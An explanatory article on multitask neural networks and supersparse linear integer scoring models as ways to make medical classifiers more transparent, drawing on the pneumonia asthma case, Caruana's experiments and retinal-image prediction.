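# Multitask Learning and Supersparse Linear Integer Models as Routes to More Transparent Neural Classifiers

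## Two ways to see what a classifier has learned

A classifier uses measurements to sort cases into classes, such as loan applicants into likely and unlikely to repay, or hospital patients into high and low risk. In machine learning, a program fits the classifier to past cases with known outcomes (the training data), instead of a person writing it by hand. The developers then check it on other past cases that were not used in the fitting (the test data).

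Many accurate classifiers are neural networks, which don't show the rule behind their answers. Researchers have tried two remedies. Multitask learning keeps the network and trains it to predict additional quantities that people can inspect alongside the main answer. A supersparse linear integer model, or SLIM, is a linear model that adds up whole-number points from a short table, which a computer finds by exact optimization. Because SLIM contains no neural network, it can make a neural classifier transparent only by replacing all or part of it, such as the last step.

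### What a neural network computes

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained a network small enough to describe in full. Its input layer takes 63 numbers about a patient, such as age, temperature and whether the patient has asthma, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Behind the inputs sits a hidden layer of eight units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight of its own, adds up the products and passes the sum through a smooth curve s, typically S-shaped. The single output unit then does the same with the eight results:

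h_k = s(w_k0 + w_k1·x_1 + … + w_k63·x_63), for k = 1 to 8

predicted risk = s(v_0 + v_1·h_1 + … + v_8·h_8)

Training means adjusting the weights w and v. The program compares the output with what happened to the patient (0 for survival, 1 for death), changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next patient. Cooper and colleagues ran 20,000 passes through the training data, which took about 24 hours on a workstation of the time.

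The finished network had roughly 600 weights, few enough to print on a couple of pages, but reading them would not show how the network uses asthma. Asthma enters through eight weights, and how much each one changes its hidden unit's output depends on the patient's other 62 inputs. The same finding can raise one patient's predicted risk and lower another's, so no single number describes its effect. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that a trained network is hard to inspect and hard to correct with medical knowledge that the data lack. Larger networks make both problems worse. The network in *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997), trained on the same patients, had 64 hidden units, dozens of outputs and more than 4,000 weights.

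Logistic regression, the standard statistical method in medicine, is much easier to interpret than a neural network. It also turns a weighted sum into a probability, but it has no hidden layer. In its basic form, each input has one coefficient, whose sign shows whether the input raises or lowers the predicted risk.

### The pneumonia records and the asthma rule

The networks came out of a project on the cost of health care in Pittsburgh. Hospital treatment for pneumonia is expensive and many patients do just as well at home, so the researchers wanted a model to help doctors decide whom to admit. Their records covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died. Each record contained 46 findings from the time of admission. The researchers used 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing.

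All 14,199 were hospital patients. To use their records to give advice about home treatment, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying under hospital care would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They stated this assumption and explained that they needed it because a trial that sent severely ill people home at random would be unethical.

One of the competing methods produced rules in plain words. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example: if the patient is younger than 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict low risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner also found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. That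 rule later became famous, but the 1995 paper does not include it.

This is medically backwards, but the pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than patients in general. In a talk abstract, Caruana (2017), *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. The explanation came from doctors at a project meeting, who according to the abstract thought it "probably" right. Neither account reports a check against treatment records, so it is best treated as a very plausible interpretation by people who knew the wards. Either way, the assumption about home treatment fails for asthma patients, and a model that marked them as low risk could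 have led doctors to send home people whom hospital care was keeping alive.

The most accurate models in the study were neural networks, but the team decided against trying them on patients. The rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, so the researchers reasoned that the network surely had too. They knew of several ways to repair this. They could retrain the network without the asthma patients, drop asthma from the inputs, or relabel those patients as high risk. But they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that no rule had revealed. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible case, since pregnant women with pneumonia may also get unusually aggressive treatment. The team used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same wrong lesson about asthma, but the error was in one coefficient, which someone could change from negative to zero or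 to a positive number.

As far as these accounts go, nobody showed directly that the network treated asthma as protective, though it was a strong inference from the rules. Later work made the general worry look justified. In the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues went back to the same records with a generalized additive model, which adds up one readable curve per input plus a few curves for pairs of inputs. They found the asthma pattern again, along with two similar patterns that the original study had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each appeared to lower the risk of death.

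The rejected networks were multitask networks, which the researchers had trained to predict laboratory results along with the risk of death. The extra outputs were meant to improve accuracy, and Caruana's 1997 paper does not aim to make what the network learns intelligible. The team still found the networks too opaque to use, so the claim that extra outputs can make a network more transparent needs separate evidence.

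### Measuring accuracy

How much accuracy the team gave up depends on the measure. The share of correct answers is a poor measure here because about 90% of the patients survived. A classifier that labels everybody low risk would be right about 90% of the time but would identify none of the patients who died.

Two rates separate the kinds of error. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that a classifier labels positive, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it labels positive. Which class counts as positive is a matter of convention. Ambrosino and colleagues chose "low risk", so a false positive in their work is a patient whom the rules marked as low risk and who died. Among their 4,352 test patients, 3,901 survived and 451 died. One of their rule sets marked 2,838 of the survivors as low risk, a true positive rate of 2,838/3,901 or 73%, and also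 88 of those who died, a false positive rate of 88/451 or 20%. By raising the penalty for a false positive they obtained a whole series of rule sets, three of which show the trade:

| Penalty for a false positive (false negative = 1) | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of all cases right | Deaths among patients marked low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 94% | 90% | 9.8% |
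| 10 | 73% | 20% | 74% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 39% | 3% | 45% | 1.0% |

The clinicians on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% among the patients marked low risk. The rule set with a penalty of 30 best fits that goal, but it misclassifies more than half of all patients, nearly always by overestimating their risk.

A network or a logistic regression gives a probability instead of a fixed label, so its users can choose among such trade-offs by shifting the threshold. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes it in one number. The AUC equals the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, suppose a model predicts a risk of death of 30% and 10% for two patients who died, and 20%, 8%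 and 5% for three who survived. Pairing each patient who died with each who survived gives six pairs. The patient who died has the higher predicted risk in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving all five predictions changes the stated risks but leaves the AUC at 0.83. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 200 patients a 5% risk of death, we would expect about 10 to die. If 20 die, the model is badly calibrated for this group, even if it ranks patients well.

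The network's lead on these measures varied between datasets. Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the network against 0.77 for logistic regression on one set of pneumonia records, but a gap of only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. The wide gap probably belongs to the 2,287 patients studied by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005). *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* reports that a multitask network was the best of eleven models on those patients. On the larger set, a gap of 0.02 means that the network put about two more pairs in every hundred in the right order. Cooper and colleagues' 1997 comparison of eight methods, in which the network had a single output, found even smaller differences. Among the patients each model predicted to survive, the share who had died differed by no more than one percentage point between any two models. One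 point matters when the error rates run from below 1% to about 3%, but most of the differences were too small to tell from chance. Choosing a model it could read therefore lost the team little accuracy on the larger set, though it would have lost a good deal more on the smaller one.

None of these measures could have exposed the asthma problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same care, so rating asthma patients as low risk improves a model's test score.

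### Scoring systems made by hand

Medicine has long used models much simpler than a logistic regression with dozens of terms. Brian Christian, whose book *The Alignment Problem* retells the pneumonia case, goes on from it to simple models and to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, according to Books That Slay's *The Alignment Problem Summary and Analysis*. Rudin is one of the two inventors of SLIM. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, define a scoring system as a linear classifier that people can use by adding, subtracting and multiplying a few small numbers. In symbols, with points λ_j for finding x_j, it computes

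total = λ_0 + λ_1·x_1 + … + λ_P·x_P

and predicts one class if the total is above zero and the other if it is not. The constant λ_0 plays the part of the threshold: "at least 3 points" is the same rule as "points minus 2.5 is above zero".

CHADS2, a well-known example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets 1 point each for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, being 75 or older, and diabetes, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or transient ischemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply). A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points out of a possible 6. Experts agreed on these point values without using an algorithm to fit them to data.

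The developers of SAPS II, a score for the risk of death in intensive care, fitted a logistic regression to data, multiplied the coefficients by ten and rounded to the nearest whole number. A coefficient of 0.74 becomes 7 points, and one of 0.04 becomes 0, so that finding drops out of the score. The rounding errors can add up. Three findings with coefficients of 0.14 get a total of 3 points instead of 4.2. Ustun and Rudin object that rounding a good model does not generally produce the best whole-number model, and that it can change both the accuracy and the number of findings used. SLIM instead searches directly for whole-number coefficients.

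### More predictions, or a readable rule

Extra outputs and point tables are both called transparency, but they give a user different kinds of information. Suppose the pneumonia network had also predicted each patient's chance of going to intensive care. A doctor who entered an asthma patient might have seen a low risk of death next to a high chance of intensive care, and might have guessed how the two were connected. The extra output would give the doctor more information than the risk of death alone, but only about one patient at a time, and how the network gets from the 63 inputs to the risk of death would be as obscure as before. The doctor would find the chest pain pattern only by happening to enter patients with chest pain.

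With a scoring system, the doctor can see the whole rule on one card. If asthma carries −2 points, anyone can see that before the first patient arrives, and there are no hidden patterns because the card is the entire model. The card doesn't show causes, though. Asthma would get the same −2 whether it protected people from pneumonia or intensive care did, and it took doctors to tell the difference. Caruana points out in the 2017 abstract that an insurer forecasting deaths and costs would do better with the asthma pattern left in, since the patients it insures will go on receiving intensive care. The pattern becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the score to decide who gets that care.

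## How one network learns several outputs at once

In the single-output pneumonia network, one unit turned eight hidden values into a risk of death. A multitask network has the same kind of input and hidden layers, but with several outputs behind them. The main output is the prediction that the classifier exists to make. The extra outputs, which many papers call auxiliary outputs, are further quantities such as laboratory results. All the outputs use the same hidden layers, hence the name shared layers, and the hidden values for a given patient are the shared representation. Each output then has weights of its own, known as its head. The network computes the hidden values h_1 to h_K from the inputs with the weights w, just as the single-output network does. With one extra output, the two heads then compute

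main output = v_1·h_1 + … + v_K·h_K

extra output = u_1·h_1 + … + u_K·h_K

The extra output does not appear in the formula for the main output, so a developer could delete the weights u after training without changing any main prediction. Extra outputs affect the main output only during training, by changing the shared weights w.

### One training step

For each training case, the program computes a loss for each output, which is a number that grows with that output's error. It then adds the losses, using a weight β that the developers choose:

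total loss = L_main + β·L_extra

With more extra outputs the sum simply has more terms, each with its own weight, as in the general formula in *CRLoMTL* (2026).

The program next works out the gradient, which shows how the total loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights v affect only the main output, so only L_main changes them, and only L_extra changes u. The shared weights affect both outputs, so their gradient is the sum of two gradients. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, write this out for a network with two outputs and squared errors. Apart from a scaling factor, the shared weight w_kj from input x_j to hidden unit k changes by

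change in w_kj = η·(v_k·e_main + β·u_k·e_extra)·s′_k·x_j

where each e is the target minus the output, η is the step size, and s′_k is the slope of the curve s at that unit's current sum.

A small network with one input, x = 1, and one linear hidden unit, h = w·x, shows the effect. The weight w starts at 0.5 and both head weights are 1, so both outputs start at 0.5. The main target is 1, β is 1 and η is 0.1. The table gives the result of updating w once with the heads held fixed.

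| Training | Change due to main output | Change due to extra output | New w | Remaining main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main output alone | +0.05 | none | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Extra target 0.8 | +0.05 | +0.03 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Extra target −0.2 | +0.05 | −0.07 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

With an extra target of 0.8, both outputs need a larger w, and the main output improves faster than it would alone. With an extra target of −0.2, the extra output needs a smaller w, and its error is large enough to push the main output the wrong way. Lowering β to 0.5 would halve the change that the extra output makes to w, leaving −0.035, and the main output would improve again, but slowly.

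Such a conflict can be temporary, because training also adjusts the heads. In this example, w = 1, v = 1 and u = −0.2 would satisfy both targets exactly. A conflict is more likely to last when two outputs need different hidden values and there are too few hidden units to provide both.

Real networks have thousands of shared weights, and the gradients for two outputs may have the same sign on some weights and opposite signs on others. To get an overall measure, researchers multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the products. *CRLoMTL* treats a negative total as a sign of conflict. Dividing the total by the lengths of the two gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

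### Caruana's experiments

The experiments that made the method widely known are from the 1990s and used very small networks by today's standards. The first problem in Caruana's 1997 paper was steering a simulated car. The network's input was a single line of 32 pixels from a road image, and its main output was the steering direction. Eight extra outputs predicted features such as the position of the road's edges, the number of lanes and the brightness of the surface. The simulator could generate all of these labels automatically.

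The multitask network had 16 hidden units and a steering error of 0.058. Caruana trained single-task networks with 2, 4, 8 and 16 hidden units, and the best of them had an error of 0.069, so the extra outputs cut the error by 16%. All the networks used the same images. The comparison favored the single-task networks, because Caruana took the best of four sizes for them but did not tune the size of the multitask network. Caruana's explanation is that lane markings take up few pixels and are sometimes missing, so a network that learns only to steer often makes no use of them. A network that also has to locate the center line needs hidden units that respond to the markings, and the steering head can then use those units.

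Caruana tested multitask learning on real images of doors taken by a robot's camera. The two main outputs were the position of the doorknob and whether the door was single or double. Eight more outputs gave the positions and widths of parts of the doorway, which someone had to mark with a mouse. The doorknob error fell from 0.081 with the best single-task network to 0.062 with the multitask network, and the door-type error fell from 0.086 to 0.059.

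Caruana had designed both of these problems to demonstrate the method. The pneumonia records were a fairer test because other people had collected them for other reasons. They included 35 laboratory results that hospitals usually obtain only after admitting a patient. A model that helps decide on admission can't use these results as inputs, because they aren't available yet for a new patient. Since the records of past patients contained them, Caruana used them as extra outputs and kept the 30 measurements available before admission as inputs.

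Both the single-task and the multitask network learned to rank patients by risk. Caruana then picked the lowest-risk 10%, 20% and so on, and counted how many of those patients had died:

| Share of patients picked as lowest risk | Died, single-task network | Died, multitask network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83% | 0.74% | −10.8% |
| 20% | 1.44% | 1.27% | −11.8% |
| 30% | 2.10% | 1.97% | −6.2% |
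| 40% | 2.89% | 2.69% | −6.9% |
| 50% | 3.86% | 3.64% | −5.7% |

Caruana sums this up as 5–10% fewer errors. Over ten runs, only the differences at 30%, 40% and 50% were statistically significant. The differences are small in absolute terms. Of 1,000 patients in the lower-risk half, about 36 would have died instead of 39. Caruana also tried networks that predicted the laboratory results first and then used the predictions as inputs, but these did not help as much.

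Caruana also found the benefit without a neural network. He repeated the pneumonia test with a method that predicts a patient's risk from the outcomes of similar past patients, and used the laboratory results to help decide which measurements should count toward similarity. Errors again fell by 4–9%. With small training sets, the version without laboratory results needed about 50% more patients to do equally well.

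Training one network on several outputs can help some predictions more than others. *UniPACT* (2026) describes a system that reads heart traces and patient records, and compares one network for four kinds of prediction with four separate networks. Joint training raised the AUC from 0.82 to 0.91 for intensive care and from 0.90 to 0.92 for death, but left it at 0.84 for diagnosis.

### Where the improvement comes from

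Caruana traced the gains to the summed gradients in the shared layers. The simplest mechanism is that two noisy labels can contain more information than one. If death and a laboratory result both depend on how badly the lungs are working, a hidden unit that measures lung function is trained on two imperfect signals per patient, and some of the noise averages out. The clearer signal also makes it easier for the network to learn which inputs matter for that unit.

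The second label can help even without noise. Caruana's *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation* gives the example of a true-or-false hidden feature F. One output is "A or F" and the other is "not A, or F". When A is true, the first output is true regardless of F, so it provides no information about F. The second output depends on F in exactly those cases, so a network with both outputs can learn about F from every case.

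Sometimes one output learns a feature easily, and another output that uses the feature in a more complicated way then benefits from it. Caruana calls this eavesdropping. Extra outputs can also influence which of several equally good solutions the network learns. In one artificial test, the first output could use hidden representation A or B, and the second could use A or C. When trained together, both usually used A. Caruana then changed the first output so that it always used B. The second now usually used C, although A would have worked equally well, because the first output's gradients moved the shared weights away from A.

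Milanesio and colleagues worked out how large the benefit should be in a simplified linear network with equally noisy labels for both outputs. If ρ measures how similar the two heads are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then for small step sizes

error with extra output ÷ error without = 1 − ρ²·β(1 − β)/(1 + β)

The best weight β is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, whatever the value of ρ. It lowers the error by 17% if the heads are identical and by about 4% if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 0, the extra output makes no difference at any weight. Otherwise, a weight of 1 brings no gain and a larger one raises the error. The best weight in practice may be different, because the network in the theory gets an endless supply of fresh cases. Caruana's extra outputs helped make up for a shortage of data, and in the test with similar past patients the error was lowest when the extra outputs counted about as much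 as the main one.

### The shuffle test and random labels

Extra outputs add noise to the gradients, which sometimes improves a network, and they make the shared weights change faster relative to the heads. Even meaningless outputs might have these effects, so a lower error does not prove that the content of the extra labels was useful.

To separate these possibilities, Caruana devised a test that shuffles the extra labels among the training cases before training, so that one patient's laboratory results are paired with another patient's measurements and outcome. The number of outputs and the overall distribution of the labels stay the same, but the shuffled labels contain no information about the patients they are paired with. If the improvement came from noise or from faster changes in the shared weights, it should remain after the shuffling.

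Shuffling the extra labels removed the improvement in all three problems, and the error returned to about the level of a single-task network. This is good evidence that the information in the extra labels was responsible. Shuffling does not fully exclude another explanation Caruana considered, that extra outputs take up hidden units and so prevent the network from fitting accidents of the training data. To address this, Caruana tested single-task networks of several sizes, and also found that multitask networks still did better when they were larger than all the single-task networks combined.

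Later work shows that even random extra labels can change what a network learns. Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024), in *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. The graph of a network with one input is therefore made of straight segments, and each hidden unit adds a bend. The networks had to fit every training point exactly with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

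With one output, many lines can satisfy these conditions equally well. Suppose there are four points at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 with heights 0, 0, 1 and 3. Joining neighboring points with straight segments gives a line whose slope increases by 1 at x = 1 and by 1 again at x = 2. Another solution stays flat until x = 1.5, where its slope increases by 2. The penalty on the weights amounts to the total change in slope, which is 2 for both lines, so training may produce either one.

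A second output breaks the tie. Suppose its heights are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so that its slope rises by 1 at x = 1 and falls by 1 at x = 2. A hidden unit that bends both outputs at the same place, by amounts a and b, adds √(a² + b²) to the total, which is less than two separate bends would add. If both outputs bend at x = 1 and x = 2, the total is √2 + √2, or about 2.8. If the first output bends at x = 1.5 instead, the total is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Only the arrangement with shared bends is now optimal, even though the two sets of heights are unrelated.

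Nakhleh and colleagues proved that with one input and at least two outputs, joining neighboring points with straight lines is almost always the only solution. They also trained networks on five points, starting from three random initializations. With a single output they got three different curves, but after adding a second output with random labels they got the same curve each time. For two inputs, their theory is approximate, and in their experiments adding 100 random outputs led to nearly identical and often much smoother functions. In a related poster, Nakhleh (2024) reports that more random outputs produced smoother functions.

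The two results are compatible. Caruana measured errors on new cases and found that shuffled labels did not reduce them, while Nakhleh and colleagues looked at the shape of the learned function, which can change without becoming more accurate. Caruana also stopped training early, before the networks fitted the training data too closely, whereas the theory requires a perfect fit with the smallest possible weights. When comparing a multitask network with a single-task one, it is worth including a network with shuffled labels, because a difference could otherwise come merely from having more outputs.

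### Which hidden units the outputs share

The shuffle test treats the network as a closed box. Caruana also opened one, to see whether related outputs really use the same hidden units. For this purpose he needed outputs whose relationships he knew in advance, so he made up 120 small functions of six numbers, A to F, each between 0 and 1. All had the same form, for example

if A > 1/2 then B, else C

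with every possible choice and order of three different letters. One network learned all 120, each as a separate output.

Caruana then measured how sensitive each output was to each hidden unit. He compared these sensitivities for each pair of outputs by rank correlation, which is high when both outputs depend most, and least, on the same units. The function above and "if A > 1/2 then E, else C" use A and C in the same way, so they count as closely related. "If B > 1/2 then A, else F" also shares two letters with the first function but uses them differently, and "if F > 1/2 then E, else D" shares none.

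The more closely two functions were related, the more their outputs relied on the same hidden units. Pairs with no letter in common had a slightly negative correlation, meaning they tended to use different units. Sharing a letter in the "if" part mattered more than sharing one elsewhere. The network learned these relationships from the labels alone.

The correlations are direct but limited evidence about the inside of a multitask network. They show that two outputs depend on the same units, but not what those units compute. Caruana could interpret the correlations only because he had written the functions himself and knew how much they overlapped. With a laboratory result and a risk of death, nobody knows the correct amount of overlap beforehand.

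Because the 1997 paper aimed only at accuracy, not intelligibility, Caruana expected users to ignore the extra outputs once the system was running, and advised developers to let them get worse if that helped the main output. He found that outputs perform best at different points in training, and recommended saving a copy of the network at each output's best point. The copy with the best main output may therefore have mediocre extra outputs, which is harmless if nobody reads them but a problem if they are meant to inform a doctor.

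### When extra outputs hurt

In Caruana's experiments, multitask learning sometimes increased error. In one pneumonia experiment, he gave the multitask network an additional output that predicted death directly instead of ranking patients. Errors fell by 10.8% among the lowest-risk tenth of patients, where direct prediction works well, but rose by 1.9% in the lowest-risk half. In another experiment, a robot had to predict what its sensors would detect 1, 2, 4 and 8 meters ahead. Joint training cut the error by 10.9% at 8 meters and raised it by 2.7% at 1 meter. Neither increase was statistically significant, but Caruana suspected that joint training helps hard predictions, possibly at the expense of easy ones. He also warned that a multitask network often did worse than separate networks if training stopped at the wrong time or the shared layer was too small.

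Kang (2025) reports much larger losses in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*. Kang trained a network with two shared layers to predict electrical resistivity, hardness and whether an alloy can form a glass-like solid. The data included 52,388 measurements of resistivity but only 800 of hardness and 840 of glass formation, and few alloys had more than one label. For each alloy, the loss function included only the outputs that had labels. Kang gave hardness a weight of 65 and glass formation a weight of 62 to compensate for their fewer measurements.

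Joint training made both numerical predictions worse. Kang measured them by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. R² fell from 0.897 to 0.842 for resistivity and from 0.832 to 0.724 for hardness. For glass formation, the share of positive alloys that the network found rose from 62% to 67%, and a more elaborate version found 72%. But the AUC for glass formation fell slightly in both versions, so they probably labeled more alloys positive without getting better at distinguishing positive alloys from negative ones.

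Kang blames the losses partly on conflicting gradients, but the evidence for this is weak. The abstract gives angles of 66–75° between the gradients, and angles below 90° would mean that they partly agree. The cosines reported later in the paper are practically zero, which corresponds to right angles. These measurements may not mean much anyway, because according to *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), comparing gradients shows how two outputs are related only if at least about 30% of training cases have labels for both.

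The unequal amounts of data are a better explanation. When Kang kept only 5,000 of the resistivity measurements, R² for hardness was 0.866, about as good as a network trained on hardness alone. It fell to 0.756 with 25,000 measurements and to 0.668 with all of them. Multiplying the losses for the rarer outputs by 65 did not solve the problem, and Kang suggests that it made training unstable. With milder weights and PCGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that directly opposes another, R² for hardness rose from 0.761 to 0.855, while R² for resistivity fell from 0.874 to 0.852. Kang cautions that these results come from one dataset, but they suggest a risk for classifiers with a rare main label, since an extra output with far more data could dominate the shared layers.

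Training goals can have opposing gradients without clearly harming performance. *MTV* (2026) reports that in an image network with several training goals, the gradients of the pairs it examined opposed each other in 16–24% of training batches. Their average cosines were still positive, at 0.14 to 0.27, and adding goals caused no clear losses. By contrast, *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) found both conflicting gradients and lower average scores on all five of its benchmarks when one model learned to interpret and generate images. *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (2025) acknowledges that whether the conflicts cause such losses is still debated.

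Nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which extra outputs will help. *MTL-MHOL* (2026), a paper on predicting online conversions such as purchases, cites a review in which 20 of 34 studies found an improvement over single-task models and the others had mixed or inconsistent results. Caruana's 1997 advice to test the method on each new problem still holds.

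## What extra outputs reveal and what they leave hidden

Extra outputs can make a network more transparent only if people read them alongside the main output. Invented figures for the asthma case illustrate how much a second output can add.

Suppose a pneumonia network predicts both the risk of death and the chance of admission to intensive care, and both outputs are well calibrated. Two patients have the same predicted risk of death, 3%. Patient A, who has no asthma, has a 4% chance of going to intensive care, while Patient B, who has asthma, has an 85% chance. A doctor who saw only the risk of death would treat them alike.

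The risk of death is an average over patients who go to intensive care and patients who don't. If p is the chance of intensive care, then

risk of death = p·(risk in intensive care) + (1 − p)·(risk elsewhere)

The first term can't be negative, so the risk elsewhere is at most the risk of death divided by 1 − p. This limit is 0.03/0.96, or about 3.1%, for patients like A and 0.03/0.15, or 20%, for patients like B. With the second output, the doctor can see that B's low risk may depend on intensive care, while A's low risk can hardly depend on it.

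The two outputs don't determine where in the range the true figure lies. If the death rate for patients like B is 2% in intensive care, it must be 8.7% elsewhere, but if it is 3% in intensive care, it is also 3% elsewhere. Even the exact figure would describe the asthma patients whom doctors chose not to send to intensive care, who were probably less ill than B.

An extra output can also mislead a reader who looks at it alone. Caruana proposed using the length of stay in the pneumonia records as an extra output because it takes a range of values, while the main label is only "lived" or "died". But he warned that patients at very high risk might have short stays because they die early. A predicted stay of three days could therefore mean a quick recovery or an early death, and the reader needs the predicted risk of death to tell which is more likely.

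An output that helps training is also not always worth displaying. In one of Caruana's artificial problems, the main output was an S-shaped function of A + B and the extra output was the same function of A − B, for random A and B. The two values were practically uncorrelated, so knowing one would not have helped anyone predict the other. Adding the extra output still reduced the error on the main output slightly, from 0.0648 to 0.0631, because the network had to compute A and B for both.

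### Reading age and blood pressure from the eye

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, gave an early demonstration of how many quantities a network can extract from one picture. They trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. The data came from UK Biobank, a long-term health study of British volunteers, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. One network predicted sex and smoking together. Another predicted age, blood pressure, body mass index and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar.

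The table gives results for patients who were not in the training data. The HbA1c figures come from EyePACS and the others from UK Biobank.

| Output | Measure | Network | Without the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | average error, years | 3.26 | 7.06 |
| Systolic blood pressure | average error, mmHg | 11.35 | 14.57 |
| Body mass index | average error | 3.29 | 3.62 |
| HbA1c | average error, percentage points | 1.39 | 1.67 |
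| Sex | AUC | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoker | AUC | 0.71 | 0.50 |

For comparison, the last column of the first four rows gives the error from guessing the average for every patient. The network accounted for only 9% of the variation in HbA1c between patients, even though an error of 1.39 points sounds usable. Predicted blood pressure rose with true blood pressure up to about 150 mmHg and then leveled off, so the predictions were poor for patients with the highest pressure.

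Standard calculators of heart risk use age, sex, smoking and blood pressure, so Poplin and colleagues reasoned that a network might predict that risk directly. They trained one to predict major cardiac events within five years. Of the 11,835 test patients with no earlier event, only 105 had one in that time. The network's AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a European risk calculator, and 0.66 for age alone. Adding the network's prediction to SCORE left the AUC at 0.72.

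These figures are consistent with a network that estimates age and blood pressure from the retinal image and calculates heart risk from them, but also with one that detects blood vessel damage without estimating age. The age output doesn't show which is right, particularly as it came from a different network. The comparison is also imprecise because there were so few events, and later results for retinal prediction are more favorable. *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images* found that in people with type 2 diabetes, a retinal prediction performed about as well as a clinical risk score and predicted cardiac events independently of clinical and genetic risk.

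Poplin and colleagues also made heat maps of the parts of the eye that influenced each prediction, and three eye doctors described the maps without knowing which prediction each was for. The doctors found blood vessels highlighted in 98% of the maps for systolic blood pressure and 95% of those for age. The maps for sex most often highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. For body mass index, 99% of the maps had no specific pattern. Because the maps came from smaller and less accurate networks, one for each prediction, they are evidence about where the information lies in the eye but only indirect evidence about how the more accurate networks found it. According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, the specific features behind the prediction of sex are still hard to identify, even with heat maps.

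Newer networks are only slightly more accurate. *The German National Cohort* tested seven designs on another large population and obtained errors of 2.96 to 3.18 years for age and 10.8 to 11.4 mmHg for systolic pressure. Because such different designs had similar errors, it is probably the photographs that limit accuracy.

Researchers have also studied the prediction errors themselves. A team at Tohoku University in Japan trained networks on 50,595 eye photographs from healthy adults, with age as the main output and HbA1c as an extra output. The extra output is used only in training, according to The Ophthalmologist's *Retinal Age as Disease Biomarker* (2026), so patients need no blood test. The team subtracted each patient's true age from the predicted age. Tohoku University's *AI Can Use a Photo of the Eye to Estimate Retinal Age* reports that this gap was larger in people with diabetes,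 heart disease or a past stroke than in others of the same age and sex. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, with 71,343 UK Biobank participants, also linked the gap to dementia and deaths from all causes.

Here people learn something by comparing an output with a fact they already know, so the comparison is less useful when the output is inaccurate. The Tohoku networks had an average error of 2.78 years on patients like those in training and 3.39 years in a small outside group, but 8.63 years in a larger one of 4,992 eyes, according to HealthDay's *AI model of retinal age can predict clinical aging* (2026). Guessing the average age would have produced a smaller error in either of Poplin and colleagues' test groups, though ages may have varied more in the larger outside group. A retina might also look old for other reasons. *Macula- Versus Disc-Centered Fundus Photography* reports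 a strong association between macular degeneration, a disease of the eye itself, and the gap between predicted and actual age among patients of a London eye hospital. The average error also depended on where the camera pointed, and was 7.1 years for photographs centered on the macula, the area of sharpest vision, and 7.8 years for photographs of the same eyes centered on the optic disc.

### Findings next to a diagnosis

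Some extra outputs name things that a specialist can see, unlike a predicted age, which no doctor can check by looking at a retina. The seven-point checklist for melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, lists patterns that dermatologists look for in a magnified image of the skin, such as an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil or irregular streaks. Each suspicious pattern scores points, and a total at or above a threshold means suspected melanoma. Kawahara, Daneshvar and colleagues (2018), in *7-Point Checklist and Skin Lesion Classification using Multi-Task Multi-Modal Neural Nets*, trained a network to report all seven findings along with a diagnosis, and published the 1,011 cases they used. If the network reports a blue-whitish veil, a dermatologist can look at the image and agree or disagree.

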